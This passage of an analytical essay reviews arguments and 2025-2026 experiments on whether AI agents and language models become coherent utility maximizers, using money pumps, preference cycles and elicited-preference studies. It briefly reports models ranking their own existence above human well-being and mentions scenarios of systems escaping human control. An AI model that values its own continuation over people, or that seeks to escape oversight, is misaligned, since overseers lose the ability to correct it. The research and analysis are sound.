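One of his examples is the Allais paradox, in which people commonly violate independence. Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Each gamble in the second pair is a 10% chance of playing the corresponding gamble in the first, so independence requires the same choice in both pairs.

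Someone can exploit this agent with a switch and two ten-sided dice that give a number from 00 to 99. With the switch at A, the agent wins $1 million on 90 to 99. With the switch at B, it wins $5 million on 91 to 99. The switch starts at A, and the agent pays a cent to move it to B. The die for the first digit is then rolled. If it shows 9, A now gives $1 million for certain and B gives a 90% chance of $5 million, so the agent pays another cent to move the switch back. Otherwise, the agent wins nothing under either setting. In both cases, the agent has paid for an outcome it could have had for free by leaving the switch at A.

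A person can see that these payments are wasteful without knowing the independence axiom, and Yudkowsky thinks that is enough for optimization to remove them. A programmer who noticed the payments would want to stop them, reinforcement learning would make them less likely, and an agent with goals would prefer to keep its money. Each of these would happen only if removing the behaviour took a reasonable amount of computation.

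Perfect coherence requires more computation than any real agent can do, which is why the thesis says only that agents will *appear* coherent. Suppose an agent gives a mathematical conjecture a probability of 40%. It is then asked for the probability that the conjecture and a certain lemma are both true, realizes that the lemma would help prove the conjecture, and answers 60%. These answers are incoherent, because two statements can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, and the agent received no outside evidence in between that could explain the change. Yudkowsky expects even advanced agents to make some slips like this. He argues only that any slip large enough to matter and simple enough for people to predict would also be simple enough for the agent to find and remove.

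That step assumes that the agent can look for its own inconsistencies at least as easily as people can. A tester with a copy of a language model can give it the same choice in thousands of separate conversations and compare the answers, which the model cannot do from inside any one conversation.

Yudkowsky lists several exceptions himself:

- An optimization process might be strong enough to produce an advanced agent and still be certain to overlook some particular incoherence. The agent's later efforts to improve itself would have to leave it alone too.
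- Some incoherence might do the agent no harm, so that removing it would not be worth even a little computation.
- Some highly optimized designs might depart from probability theory and decision theory for reasons nobody has thought of.
- There might be something better than probability theory and decision theory.
- Developers might make a powerful agent by running fixed algorithms on enormous amounts of computing power, and then prevent it from changing itself or building other agents.

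A companion page, *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* (Yudkowsky and alexei, 2015), explains why the last exception would be hard to achieve. It argues that an agent powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival has probably already been strongly optimized, and that if it hasn't, it will probably optimize itself later. Such an agent would remain visibly incoherent only if both kinds of optimization failed. Language models are hard to classify here because their developers apply vast computing power to known training algorithms, but training is also an optimization process that reshapes the network.

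Because of these exceptions, Yudkowsky advises against making the coherence of advanced agents an assumption that a plan for safe AI depends on.

### Three ways the thesis could be false

The thesis could fail if an agent's situation changes after training, a point for which Bales cites the writer Wei Dai. No process can train or test an agent in every situation, and an agent may behave incoherently in situations very different from those it was trained in. There is reason to expect coherent behaviour in new situations similar to training, because a policy that would score better there would probably have scored better in training too, and training would have favoured it.

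Training on a wide enough range of situations might change this. An agent could learn to calculate expected utilities explicitly and keep doing so in any situation. It would then be coherent in unfamiliar situations, but its utility function might be very hard to predict there, because training would not have tested the utilities it assigns to unfamiliar outcomes.

Making a system coherent might also cost more than it saves. Suppose a purchasing system makes a million decisions a year, and ten of them fall into a preference cycle and lose three cents each. The cycle costs 30 cents a year. If checking each decision against earlier ones adds a hundredth of a cent of computation, preventing that loss costs $100 a year. Cheaper computing would justify the check only if it brought that total below 30 cents. But if an adversary discovered the cycle and ran it 10,000 times, the system would lose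 $300, which is more than the check costs.

As a safety measure, some developers might train their systems to use little computation, and so accept more incoherence than the market price of computing would justify. They would be at a disadvantage against competitors who penalized their systems' use of computation only in line with its market price, and the disadvantage would grow as that price fell.

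Finally, developers might want the incoherence. If they don't know which moral theory is right, they could build a system in which each part follows one theory and a randomly chosen part makes each decision. Such a system could pay to make a change on Monday and pay to reverse it on Tuesday. The developers might tolerate that because they know of no acceptable way to combine the theories. Thornley's agents with preferential gaps are a related case, since the gaps are included to make shutdown safe.

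Incoherence may be unstable even when developers want it. One part of the divided system could use its turn to rewrite the whole system in favour of its own theory, or several parts could agree on a compromise and merge. Competition would also make the waste caused by incoherence more expensive, so developers would have to preserve the incoherence despite both market pressure and the system's own attempts to remove it.

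### The costs and benefits of being unexploitable

Bales asks whether AI systems would be optimized for full immunity to money pumps. He grants that advanced AI will be heavily optimized, since developers work to make systems more capable, abandon the less capable ones, and use AI itself to generate training data and discover better training methods. This should make systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be, but it would make them completely unexploitable only if the last remaining weaknesses were worth removing.

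Human institutions suggest that competition may not remove exploitable behaviour. Companies face intense competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Democracies have a similar weakness, because one government can reverse another's preferences. Bales infers that being exploitable does these institutions little harm, or that the benefits of majority voting outweigh the harm.

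The comparison between a company's board and a network has limits. A board rarely votes on every pair of options, and its chair can refuse to reopen a decision, so the board may not be exploitable even if its voting rule is. Developers can also adjust a network directly, which companies can't do with their directors' preferences.

Bales also considers whether intelligence might make an agent more exploitable. Humans violate the axioms of expected utility in ways that many animals don't, perhaps because a creature that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that is consistent with this idea. Separate groups of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence and by coherence, and those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These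 rankings are impressions, however, and people may know more about the conflicts inside an organization than inside an animal.

Immunity to money pumps is less beneficial than it looks, because a money pump does no harm unless someone runs it. To run one, an exploiter must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control the goods involved. For example, people who have none of a rare mineral can't exploit an AI system's cyclic preferences about it. Ordinary events can also lead an agent round a cycle without an exploiter, as with Omohundro's driver, but Bales thinks this justifies immunity only to the cycles that are likely to arise naturally.

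An agent that is immune to money pumps can also still be exploited through lies, threats or better information, and an exploiter who finds no preference cycle can use those instead. Bales leaves open whether exploitation between AI systems would be different. An AI system that obtained another's source code might find money pumps more practical than people do. A model whose parameters are public would be similarly exposed, because anyone could search a copy for cycles.

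Against these benefits Bales sets three costs:

- *Effort.* Developers could use the same work to teach the system more about finance, which would protect it against better-informed traders. With enough optimization they might be able to do both.
- *Computation.* Thirty yes-or-no facts about the world can combine in more than a billion ways, and exact expected-utility maximization over descriptions that fine quickly becomes intractable. An agent that only behaves as if it were maximizing must somehow have solved the same problem. Coarser descriptions and approximations are manageable, so Bales treats this as a real cost but not a decisive one.
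- *Successors that want something else.* Suppose a system that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A is designing its successor. To give the successor transitive preferences, it must drop one of its own. If it drops the preference for C over A and gives the successor the opposite one, the successor will pay to exchange C for A. By the designer's preferences, the successor is then spending money to make things worse.

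The last drawback arises only if the designer cares about the outcome regardless of who brings it about. When it does arise, it damages the coherence argument more than the other drawbacks do, because it gives an incoherent agent its own reason not to produce coherent agents.

Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits. He replaces the original premise with a weaker one, that optimization will push AI systems toward behaving like unexploitable agents, especially in situations they are likely to meet, and even more in those where exploitation is a serious risk. One version is that they will be coherent in most of their dealings with people and immune to the kinds of exploitation that people can carry out.

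This claim is about the situations a system will meet, so it can't support predictions about every possible decision tree. It is also less useful for predicting rare decisions than common ones. Many arguments about AI risk concern what a system would do given a real opportunity to escape human control. Such an opportunity would be rare, and developers can't fully simulate it beforehand.

### Coherence as a pressure

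Shah points out that any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that this shows only what is logically possible. Coherence arguments could still make some kinds of behaviour more likely, because an agent that looks coherent from outside may have conflicting preferences inside, which give it a reason to change.

She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it for $2 more to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership no better than the one that cost $5. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence. But if it actually acts on a desire for better memberships and a desire to save money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, its desire to save money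 gives it a reason to change.

Grace therefore treats preferences as more than patterns in behaviour. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the conversation, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second couple will probably settle the argument and drive off. It is difficult to find anything inside a neural network that corresponds to the second couple's two wishes. Grace acknowledges that the coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a system that has nothing like preferences beyond tendencies to behave in certain ways.

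She also expects coherence to make an agent more goal-directed. If a creature has no settled view about trading ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, she thinks it is more likely to end up valuing a red ball at twelve blue ones than to start wanting an elaborate sequence of trades for its own sake. With that value settled, it would waste less and pursue its aims more effectively.

But the creature she starts with resembles an agent with a preferential gap, and such an agent can avoid losses in other ways. Thornley's rule, which forbids taking an option worse than one already turned down, prevents the loss without giving the agent a single exchange rate. If losses drive the change, it may stop once the agent no longer loses anything, and the agent may still be incoherent.

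A page that Grace wrote for AI Impacts sets out what must hold for an agent to become more coherent by its own efforts:

1. It can detect the incoherence, which may be difficult if this is a logical relation among many preferences that are hard to examine.
2. The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to give the problem priority.
3. The possibility of loss moves it toward coherence.
4. It is able to change its own preferences.

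The third condition can fail if an agent that approves of every trade in a cycle concludes that losing money must be good, since the loss is just the sum of those trades. Incoherent preferences don't determine which of them the agent should give up. People do seem to become more consistent when they notice such conflicts, but a different kind of mind might respond differently.

AI Impacts describes coherence as a pressure that may be so weak that it is often irrelevant. Grace observes that this pressure has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, since people still make the inconsistent choices described by the Allais paradox. She adds that this is uncertain evidence about machines, because engineers have built computers that quickly do things that took biological and cultural evolution far longer.

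### Which situations each pressure covers

In a piece published by AI Impacts, Grace reconstructs the argument that advanced AI avoids predictably worse options because of some combination of the processes that produced it, its own efforts, and selection among systems. These three factors act at different times and respond to different losses.

*The training algorithm* responds to losses in the training score in proportion to how often they occur. It therefore puts almost no constraint on behaviour in rare situations, as the $e/p$ bound showed, and none on losses that don't affect the score. Even when training removes a loss, it may leave the preferences that caused it. Suppose an agent keeps paying for taxis round a loop of three cities, as in Yudkowsky's version of Omohundro's example. If wasted money lowers its reward, it might learn to rank the three cities consistently, or it might learn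 never to take a third taxi in one day. Both changes save the money in training, but the second leaves the cyclic preferences in place, so anyone who offers the same trips by train can exploit them. A low loss on taxi trips doesn't determine which change a network learns. That depends on which is easier to learn and on how varied the training trips are.

Developers and markets respond to losses that people notice, such as failed tests, complaints, and sales that go to a competitor. They can react to rare situations that training missed, and one expensive incident may be enough to prompt a repair. But customers choose between whole systems, and a preference cycle that costs 30 cents a year won't stop them from buying the system that programs better. Omohundro noted that markets also put no pressure on weaknesses that nobody is exploiting yet.

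People choose or repair a system by their own standard, which need not be coherence. Grace describes an AI system that consistently values a red ball more on Tuesdays. If its owner declines to buy a ball for $13 and the system buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have wasted $2, though neither is incoherent. The owner has as much reason to correct this as to correct cyclic preferences. Other people may gain from incoherence. If the gym supplied the assistant in Grace's example, it would have no commercial reason to stop the pointless upgrades.

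*A system revising itself* could reason about offers that nobody has made, so it is the only one of the three that could plausibly cover every decision tree. Omohundro's original argument depends on self-revision, which requires all four of Grace's conditions. Bales is unsure that advanced systems would revise themselves in this way, so he bases his discussion on development instead.

Most language models in use today fail the fourth condition in a simple sense, because using them doesn't change their parameters. They can write notes for later runs, and a note such as "never swap back to something you have already given up" would protect the runs that read it, but no others, from many money pumps. A model that helps to train its successor has more influence, but it then faces Bales's problem that a coherent successor may have different preferences from the model's.

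Self-revision also makes the result harder to predict. A cycle among three options can be broken in three places, and each break leaves a different ranking. Someone who knows only that a system will make itself coherent can predict that it will stop losing money this way, but not which of the three options it will try to get.

### Long tasks and what has to be coherent

The best reason to expect these pressures to grow is that developers want systems that can complete longer tasks, and train them directly to do so. A system that keeps changing what it is trying to build won't finish a large program. The more steps, days and subjects a task involves, the more closely a system that completes it must resemble an agent pursuing a goal.

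Writers on AI safety disagree about whether these arguments require the *model* to be coherent, or only the *process* that carries out a particular task. The model is the trained network, whose parameters are the same in every conversation. The process includes the model, its instructions, the notes it keeps, its tools, and the tests that check its work.

Suppose three runs of one model manage purchases for three departments of a company and draw on a single account. Their instructions differ, so the first run prefers C to A, the second prefers B to C, and the third prefers A to B. Each run is consistent and completes its task. But a supplier who deals with all three can charge the first run a cent to swap A for C. If that department passes C to the second, the supplier can charge a cent to swap it for B, and if the second passes B to the third, the supplier can charge another cent to swap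 it for A. The company again has A but has lost three cents. The company is therefore exploitable even though no single run is, and so is the model if we treat the choices in all of its runs as expressing one set of preferences.

Those who think only the process must be coherent point out that the ways people become capable differ from the ways they become coherent. People gain influence by earning money, making useful friends and studying, but they find out what they really want by taking long walks and reflecting. Some devote their lives to inner consistency and accomplish little else. Learning about the world and learning about oneself also compete for limited time and computation. A language model learns first by imitating an enormous variety of writers and then by earning rewards, which leaves it with a tangle of habits that suit different contexts. A long task requires those habits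 to work together until the task ends.

The opposing view is that conflicting habits waste effort. If a system has one habit of simplifying a program and another of adding features, each undoes the other's work, and a compromise would serve both better. Habits directed at distant results also have an advantage, because they can lead the system to plan ways of controlling its other habits. A system that works for long enough should therefore come to act as though it had one set of goals. Sceptics reply that the data and training environment determine which habits grow stronger much more than any plans the habits produce, and that the environment may reward short-term habits.

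Nothing about neural networks prevents coherence. A person playing chess or multiplying two ten-digit numbers pursues one goal for a long time without wavering, which shows that a tangled brain can contain orderly parts. It doesn't show whether training makes such a part govern everything else the system does, since chess players still seem to have conflicting desires after the game.

Experiments on reasoning length are relevant here, though less directly than their vocabulary suggests. Hägele and colleagues gave models the same problem many times, usually at least 30, and divided their errors into *bias*, the part that is the same every time, and *variance*, the part that changes between attempts. They call the share due to variance *error-incoherence*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions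 about AI safety. Error-incoherence increased as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. It was also higher in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same problem, with similar accuracy, so the increase does not seem to be due only to harder problems taking longer.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were no more consistent and sometimes less so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

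Critics quickly objected to Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the paper switches between its technical definition of "incoherent" and the ordinary meaning. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, the results can't establish the conclusion because they also fit a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the models tested.

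The definition itself shows how far the measure is from exploitability. In the programming tasks, each attempt gets a 1 for every unit test it passes and a 0 for every test it fails. If a model passes a given test with probability $q$, then

$$\text{error}=1-q,\qquad \text{bias}^2=(1-q)^2,\qquad \text{variance}=q(1-q),$$

so the share due to variance on that test is exactly $q$. A model that improves from passing every test half the time to passing every test nine times in ten makes a fifth as many errors, and its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Two models with the same pass rate can also differ. If one passes each of two tests half the time, its share is 0.5. If the other always passes the first and never the second, its share is zero.

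This calculation ignores preferences. An agent that always swaps A for C, C for B and B for A has no variance in its choices, yet a trader can pump it for money forever. An agent that picks at random between two routes has high variance but loses nothing if it is exactly indifferent between them. The experiments weigh against the idea that working longer automatically makes a model more consistent across attempts, but they don't measure whether it keeps to one aim within a single attempt, as a long task requires.

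One result, that combining several attempts reduced error-incoherence, fits the process view rather well. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to a tenth and leaves the bias unchanged, so a process built from an erratic model can be much steadier than the model itself.

The disagreement depends partly on how developers will run their systems. If each task starts a fresh run, a model's inconsistencies across runs don't hurt its performance on any task, so training on tasks doesn't directly discourage them. If developers give a system lasting memory, or let it keep learning while it works, commitments carry over from one task to the next and the process begins to include everything the system does. People who expect this soon tend to expect coherent models too, while those who expect developers to keep runs separate see less reason to.

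The process view implies that models trained on longer tasks in 2025 and 2026 will pursue whatever goal their instructions set more steadily, and will use notes, checks and other methods to stay on course. It implies little about what the same models would prefer in another context or without a task. Some supporters add that current models don't try to get more tasks or persuade users to assign them, as they might if they valued completing tasks for its own sake. Others dispute this reading and point to tests of models such as o3 in which, they say, a wish to follow the current instructions doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour.

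The process view is only partly reassuring about safety. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that if systems are not strongly coherent, instrumental convergence (the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources) would look quite different from what earlier writers on AI risk described, if it appeared at all. But a single run that competently pursued a harmful goal for weeks could do great damage, even if the next run of the same model pursued a different one.

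If the model itself must become coherent, its preferences should grow more consistent in settings unrelated to its training tasks. Successive models trained on longer tasks should show fewer preference cycles when asked to choose between cities or medical treatments, for example, and should make the same choices whatever role their instructions assign. On the process view, a model could get much better at week-long software projects while its answers to such questions stayed as inconsistent as before.

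## Tests of whether language models choose by one utility function

Researchers can check whether a model's preferences are consistent by giving it thousands of forced choices and fitting a scale of value to the answers. A preference inferred this way is an *elicited preference*. If one scale predicts the answers well, the model is choosing as if it had one utility function, at least within the test. Studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to contradict each other. Some report that models' choices rarely form cycles, while others report that no single ranking can explain them. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how researchers define consistency and which answers they average before testing for it.

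### Fitting a scale to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". Models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers into a probability of choosing one outcome over the other. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so rather than ask about all of them, the researchers used a procedure that selects the pairs likely to be most informative.

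They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which assumes that the utility of an outcome varies randomly from one occasion to the next. Each outcome $x$ has a mean utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the model chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

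A scale with so many adjustable numbers could fit the answers it was built from without predicting others, so researchers withhold some pairs and check the scale against them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this for seven models and four kinds of outcome. One kind was policy proposals, and the other three were numbers of lives saved, compared across religions, countries or animal species. The fitted scales predicted an average of 94.4% of the withheld choices, and the worst of the 28 scales predicted 88.9%.

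Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. The more capable ones, as judged by a test of general knowledge, chose more decisively and had fewer preference cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly selected triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model tossed a coin for each pair. They conclude that value systems emerge as models grow, and they consider some of these values alarming because some models ranked their own existence above human well-being.

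They also treat the growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but this is weak evidence because the prompt forces a model to pick an option even when it has a preferential gap.

The rate of cycles depends partly on how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose a Bradley–Terry scale gives a 99% chance of choosing A over B, 99% for B over C, and therefore 99.99% for A over C. If a tester records one answer per pair, a cycle appears about once in 5,000 tries. If the outcomes are closer together, with chances of 55%, 55% and 60%, a cycle appears about once in four tries, although the underlying scale ranks the outcomes just as consistently. A varied list of outcomes contains many easy comparisons, which lowers the rate.

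A cycle rate below 1% still allows many money pumps. The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a rate of 1% would mean about 207,000 cycles, and an exploiter needs only one. The withheld pairs also come from the same list and use the same wording as the pairs that determined the scale, so high accuracy on them is a reason to expect accurate predictions for similar questions. It is much weaker evidence of what a model would choose in the middle of a negotiation or in other situations where it will be used.

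### Consistency when answers vary

A model that chooses A over B 60% of the time has no fixed answer, so testers need a definition of consistency that applies to choice rates. The most lenient definition requires only that if the model chooses A over B and B over C, each at least half the time, it also chooses A over C at least half the time.

*Strong stochastic transitivity* requires more. If the first two rates are at least one half, then

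$$P(A\succ C)\;\geq\;\max\left(P(A\succ B),\,P(B\succ C)\right).$$

If a model ranks A above B and B above C on a single scale, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. If random noise affects every option in the same way, a wider gap makes the better option win more often, so the model should choose A over C more often than it chooses A over B or B over C. A model that chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 55% of the time violates this condition, but its preferences contain no cycle. If it always acted on its most likely answer, it would take A over B, B over C, and A over C, so the simple three-swap money pump wouldn't work on it.

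A model could also have several rankings and draw one at random for each answer. It would produce the rates 0.6, 0.6 and 0.55 if it used A > B > C 55% of the time, C > B > A 35% of the time, and B > C > A and C > A > B 5% of the time each. This explanation can't fit every set of rates either, because any ranking that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B. So if A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time each, C can beat A at most 20% of the time.

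| A over B | B over C | A over C | Cycle among majorities | Strong stochastic transitivity | Possible with a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | No | Holds | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | No | Fails | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | No | Fails | No |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Yes | Fails | Yes |

Counting cycles would reveal a problem only in the last row, while testing for strong stochastic transitivity would reveal one in three of the four rows. The last row has the same rates as the predictor of people's answers about three cities. Each person in that example ranked the cities consistently, but the majority preferences formed a cycle.

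A model that samples its answers can pass all of these tests and still lose money to a trader. Suppose it chooses A over B 60% of the time, answers each offer independently, and ignores a one-cent fee on each swap. A trader who repeats refused offers can swap the model's B for A and back again in about four offers on average, collecting two cents. Since there are only two options, the loss doesn't depend on a violation of transitivity.

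### The order of the options and irrelevant additions

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. For the seven models with public parameters, the researchers could read the score the network gave each letter instead of inferring it from repeated answers.

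All twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse in both respects. Their preferences also rarely formed cycles. When a model's choices between A and B and between B and C implied a preference between A and C, Claude 4.5 Haiku followed it 85.7% of the time, and each of the other eleven did so at least 95.7% of the time. Four models had no cycles.

Buchanan and Foster summarized each model's attitude to risk by fitting

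$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return in per cent, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and a larger $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. The estimates of $\beta$ ranged from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Consider a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 35%. By these estimates, the Qwen model values them at 4.6 and 7.9 and should take the riskier one. The Ministral model values them at 3.6 and −3.1 and should take the safer one. For the models with public parameters, the formula accounted for between 89% and 98% of the variation in the score gaps.

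The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B toward two risk attitudes, and its choices came close to both targets. So training can give a model an orderly preference of this kind, at least when developers write the utility function into the training targets.

The models did much worse when the presentation changed. An unbiased model offered two identical portfolios should choose each letter half the time, but seven of the twelve chose the same letter more than 99% of the time. Buchanan and Foster observe that this costs nothing, because the portfolios are identical. But a model with this bias could lose money when two portfolios are only close in value. A trader could put whichever one the model doesn't have in the favoured position, charge a cent for the swap, then reverse the positions and charge another cent to swap back.

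Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed the models' choices. This tests the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which differs from the independence axiom for lotteries. If a model prefers A to B by odds of two to one, those odds should stay the same when a clearly inferior C is added. The researchers' index is 1 when the odds stay the same, and lower the more they change. It averaged 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.2, and 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, a factor of about 15. Such a change often leaves the model's favourite the same, since odds of thirty to one and two to one both favour A, but it could reverse the choice near a tie.

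Buchanan and Foster found the low rate of cycles after correcting the preferences for position. They asked each question in both orders and averaged away the part of the score that depended on the order. This is reasonable if position adds the same bonus to every choice, but averaging can also make cyclic preferences look transitive. For example, the rates for A over B, B over C and A over C might be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 with one order of presentation, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 with the other. The two sets of rates form cycles in opposite directions, but all three averages are 0.65, which satisfies strong stochastic transitivity.

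*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging had a similar effect on real models. The researchers gave GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 pairs of short stories, each about a violation of a moral principle such as loyalty, fairness or not causing physical harm, and asked which violation was worse. The stories covered seven principles at six levels of severity, and each pair was shown in both orders. The six levels and two orders gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in all. The researchers switched reasoning off, read the probabilities of the possible answers directly, and tested each set separately.

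| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| The majority choices fit one ranking | 36 |
| At least 90% of choices on every pair fit one ranking | 8 |
| The rates could come from a mixture of rankings | 13 |

GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in 6. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from most serious to second least serious.

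When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed the first and third tests, and they had nearly the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people give a similar ranking. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any single set. Users see a model's choices under one wording and one order at a time, so the average may describe choices that no user ever sees.

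Some changes across the sets could be reasonable. A minor act of disloyalty may be less serious than a minor unfairness, even if the gravest betrayals are worse than the gravest unfairness. This could explain differences between levels of severity, but not why the order of two stories matters.

### One noisy ranking or several

*Utility Engineering* attributes the remaining inconsistency to random noise around a single scale. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this kind of explanation in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven models with public parameters all 1,225 pairs from each of four lists of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with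 four wordings.

Noise can make observed rates violate strong stochastic transitivity by chance, especially in small samples. The researchers therefore ranked the items by how often each won, estimated how the winning rate depended on the gap between two items' scores, and simulated how large the violations would be if a single ranking with noise had produced the answers. The real violations were significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task. They remained significant when the researchers analyzed each combination of wording and order separately, so differences in presentation don't fully explain them.

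In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

The test assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every item, but Mazeika and colleagues' scale gives each outcome its own variance. If A, B and C have means of 1, 0 and −0.3 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5, their model gives A an 84% chance of beating B but only a 67% chance of beating C. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though every choice comes from one scale, so a violation of that condition doesn't by itself refute their model. The athlete example does count against it, because the model can't produce a cycle of majority choices, whatever the variances.

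Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model contains several orderly rankings, picked up from the many people who wrote or rated its training data. Their statistical model selects a ranking at random for each answer, then applies a Bradley–Terry scale with some additional noise. They report that it predicts withheld choices better than a single scale. On the runaway-car questions, it needed the equivalent of 4.9 rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 2.6 for the human answers.

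This extends the argument about text prediction from many people to a single trained model, but the evidence for it is mixed. OLMo 3 7B needed 4.9 rankings for city sizes, where the disagreement can't be about values, so the extra rankings may reflect patchy knowledge or different ways of guessing. In 8 of the 28 combinations, the fit needed only one ranking even though the earlier test had found too much inconsistency for one, so mixed rankings can't fully explain the inconsistency. In trials on artificial data, the method was also less reliable when there were five true rankings.

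Wasson and colleagues' results don't clearly contradict this proposal, although only 13 of their 60 sets of probabilities were compatible with a mixture of rankings. They required each set to fit some mixture exactly, while Chawla and colleagues asked whether a noisy mixture predicted better than a single ranking, which it can do even if it is wrong. The two groups also used different models and questions.

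### Improving one of the options

If a model prefers a statement to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of the statement to that alternative. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this idea to test whether the preferences in *Utility Engineering* extend to new cases. They took statements from that study and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, changing only the feature that made the statement attractive or unattractive. They kept the 100 sets of seven versions whose order another language model confirmed, then compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each.

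Let $p_1,\dots,p_7$ be how often a model chose each version over one of the fixed statements, from the worst version to the best. The main test requires

$$p_1\leq p_2\leq\dots\leq p_7.$$

A drop from 0.50 to 0.48 at any step counts as a failure. If a model prefers the better version when it compares the two versions directly, such a drop violates strong stochastic transitivity, but it creates a cycle in the model's preferences only if it crosses one half.

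On average, the 16 model configurations agreed with the intended order in 97.3% of direct comparisons between versions, but only 59.5% of their seven-step sequences never went down. That share ranged from 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 without assistant training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. A simple statistical model that used only the version number and the identity of the fixed statement predicted withheld choices well. When one trial in which the language model chose the ladder statement was randomly paired with one in which it didn't, the first had the higher predicted probability about 92% of the time, against 66% when the researchers shuffled the version numbers.

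Predictions can therefore be highly accurate despite many local reversals. A model can be much more likely to choose the best version than the worst even if that likelihood doesn't rise at every step in between. This is another reason why the 94.4% accuracy in Zhou and Ackerman's study doesn't prove a consistent ranking.

The strict test can also be too lenient, because it passes any sequence in which the model's choice never changes, such as one where it rejects all seven versions. For Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80.1% of sequences passed but only 58% showed a statistically significant trend, so at least 22% passed without clear evidence that the model responded to the improvements. In some of these, the fixed statement may have been so good or so bad that no improvement could change the model's choice.

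Ajayi and colleagues did not find that consistency rises with scale. In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model scored higher than both the smallest and the largest, with or without reasoning. Reasoning made more difference:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
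| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The large gains are all in one family, and reasoning made GLM-4.5 less consistent. So the results support the claim that reasoning matters more than scale for the GPT-5.4 models, but not yet for language models in general. They also don't directly contradict *Utility Engineering*, which compared a wider range of model sizes and used a more lenient standard, counting cycles.

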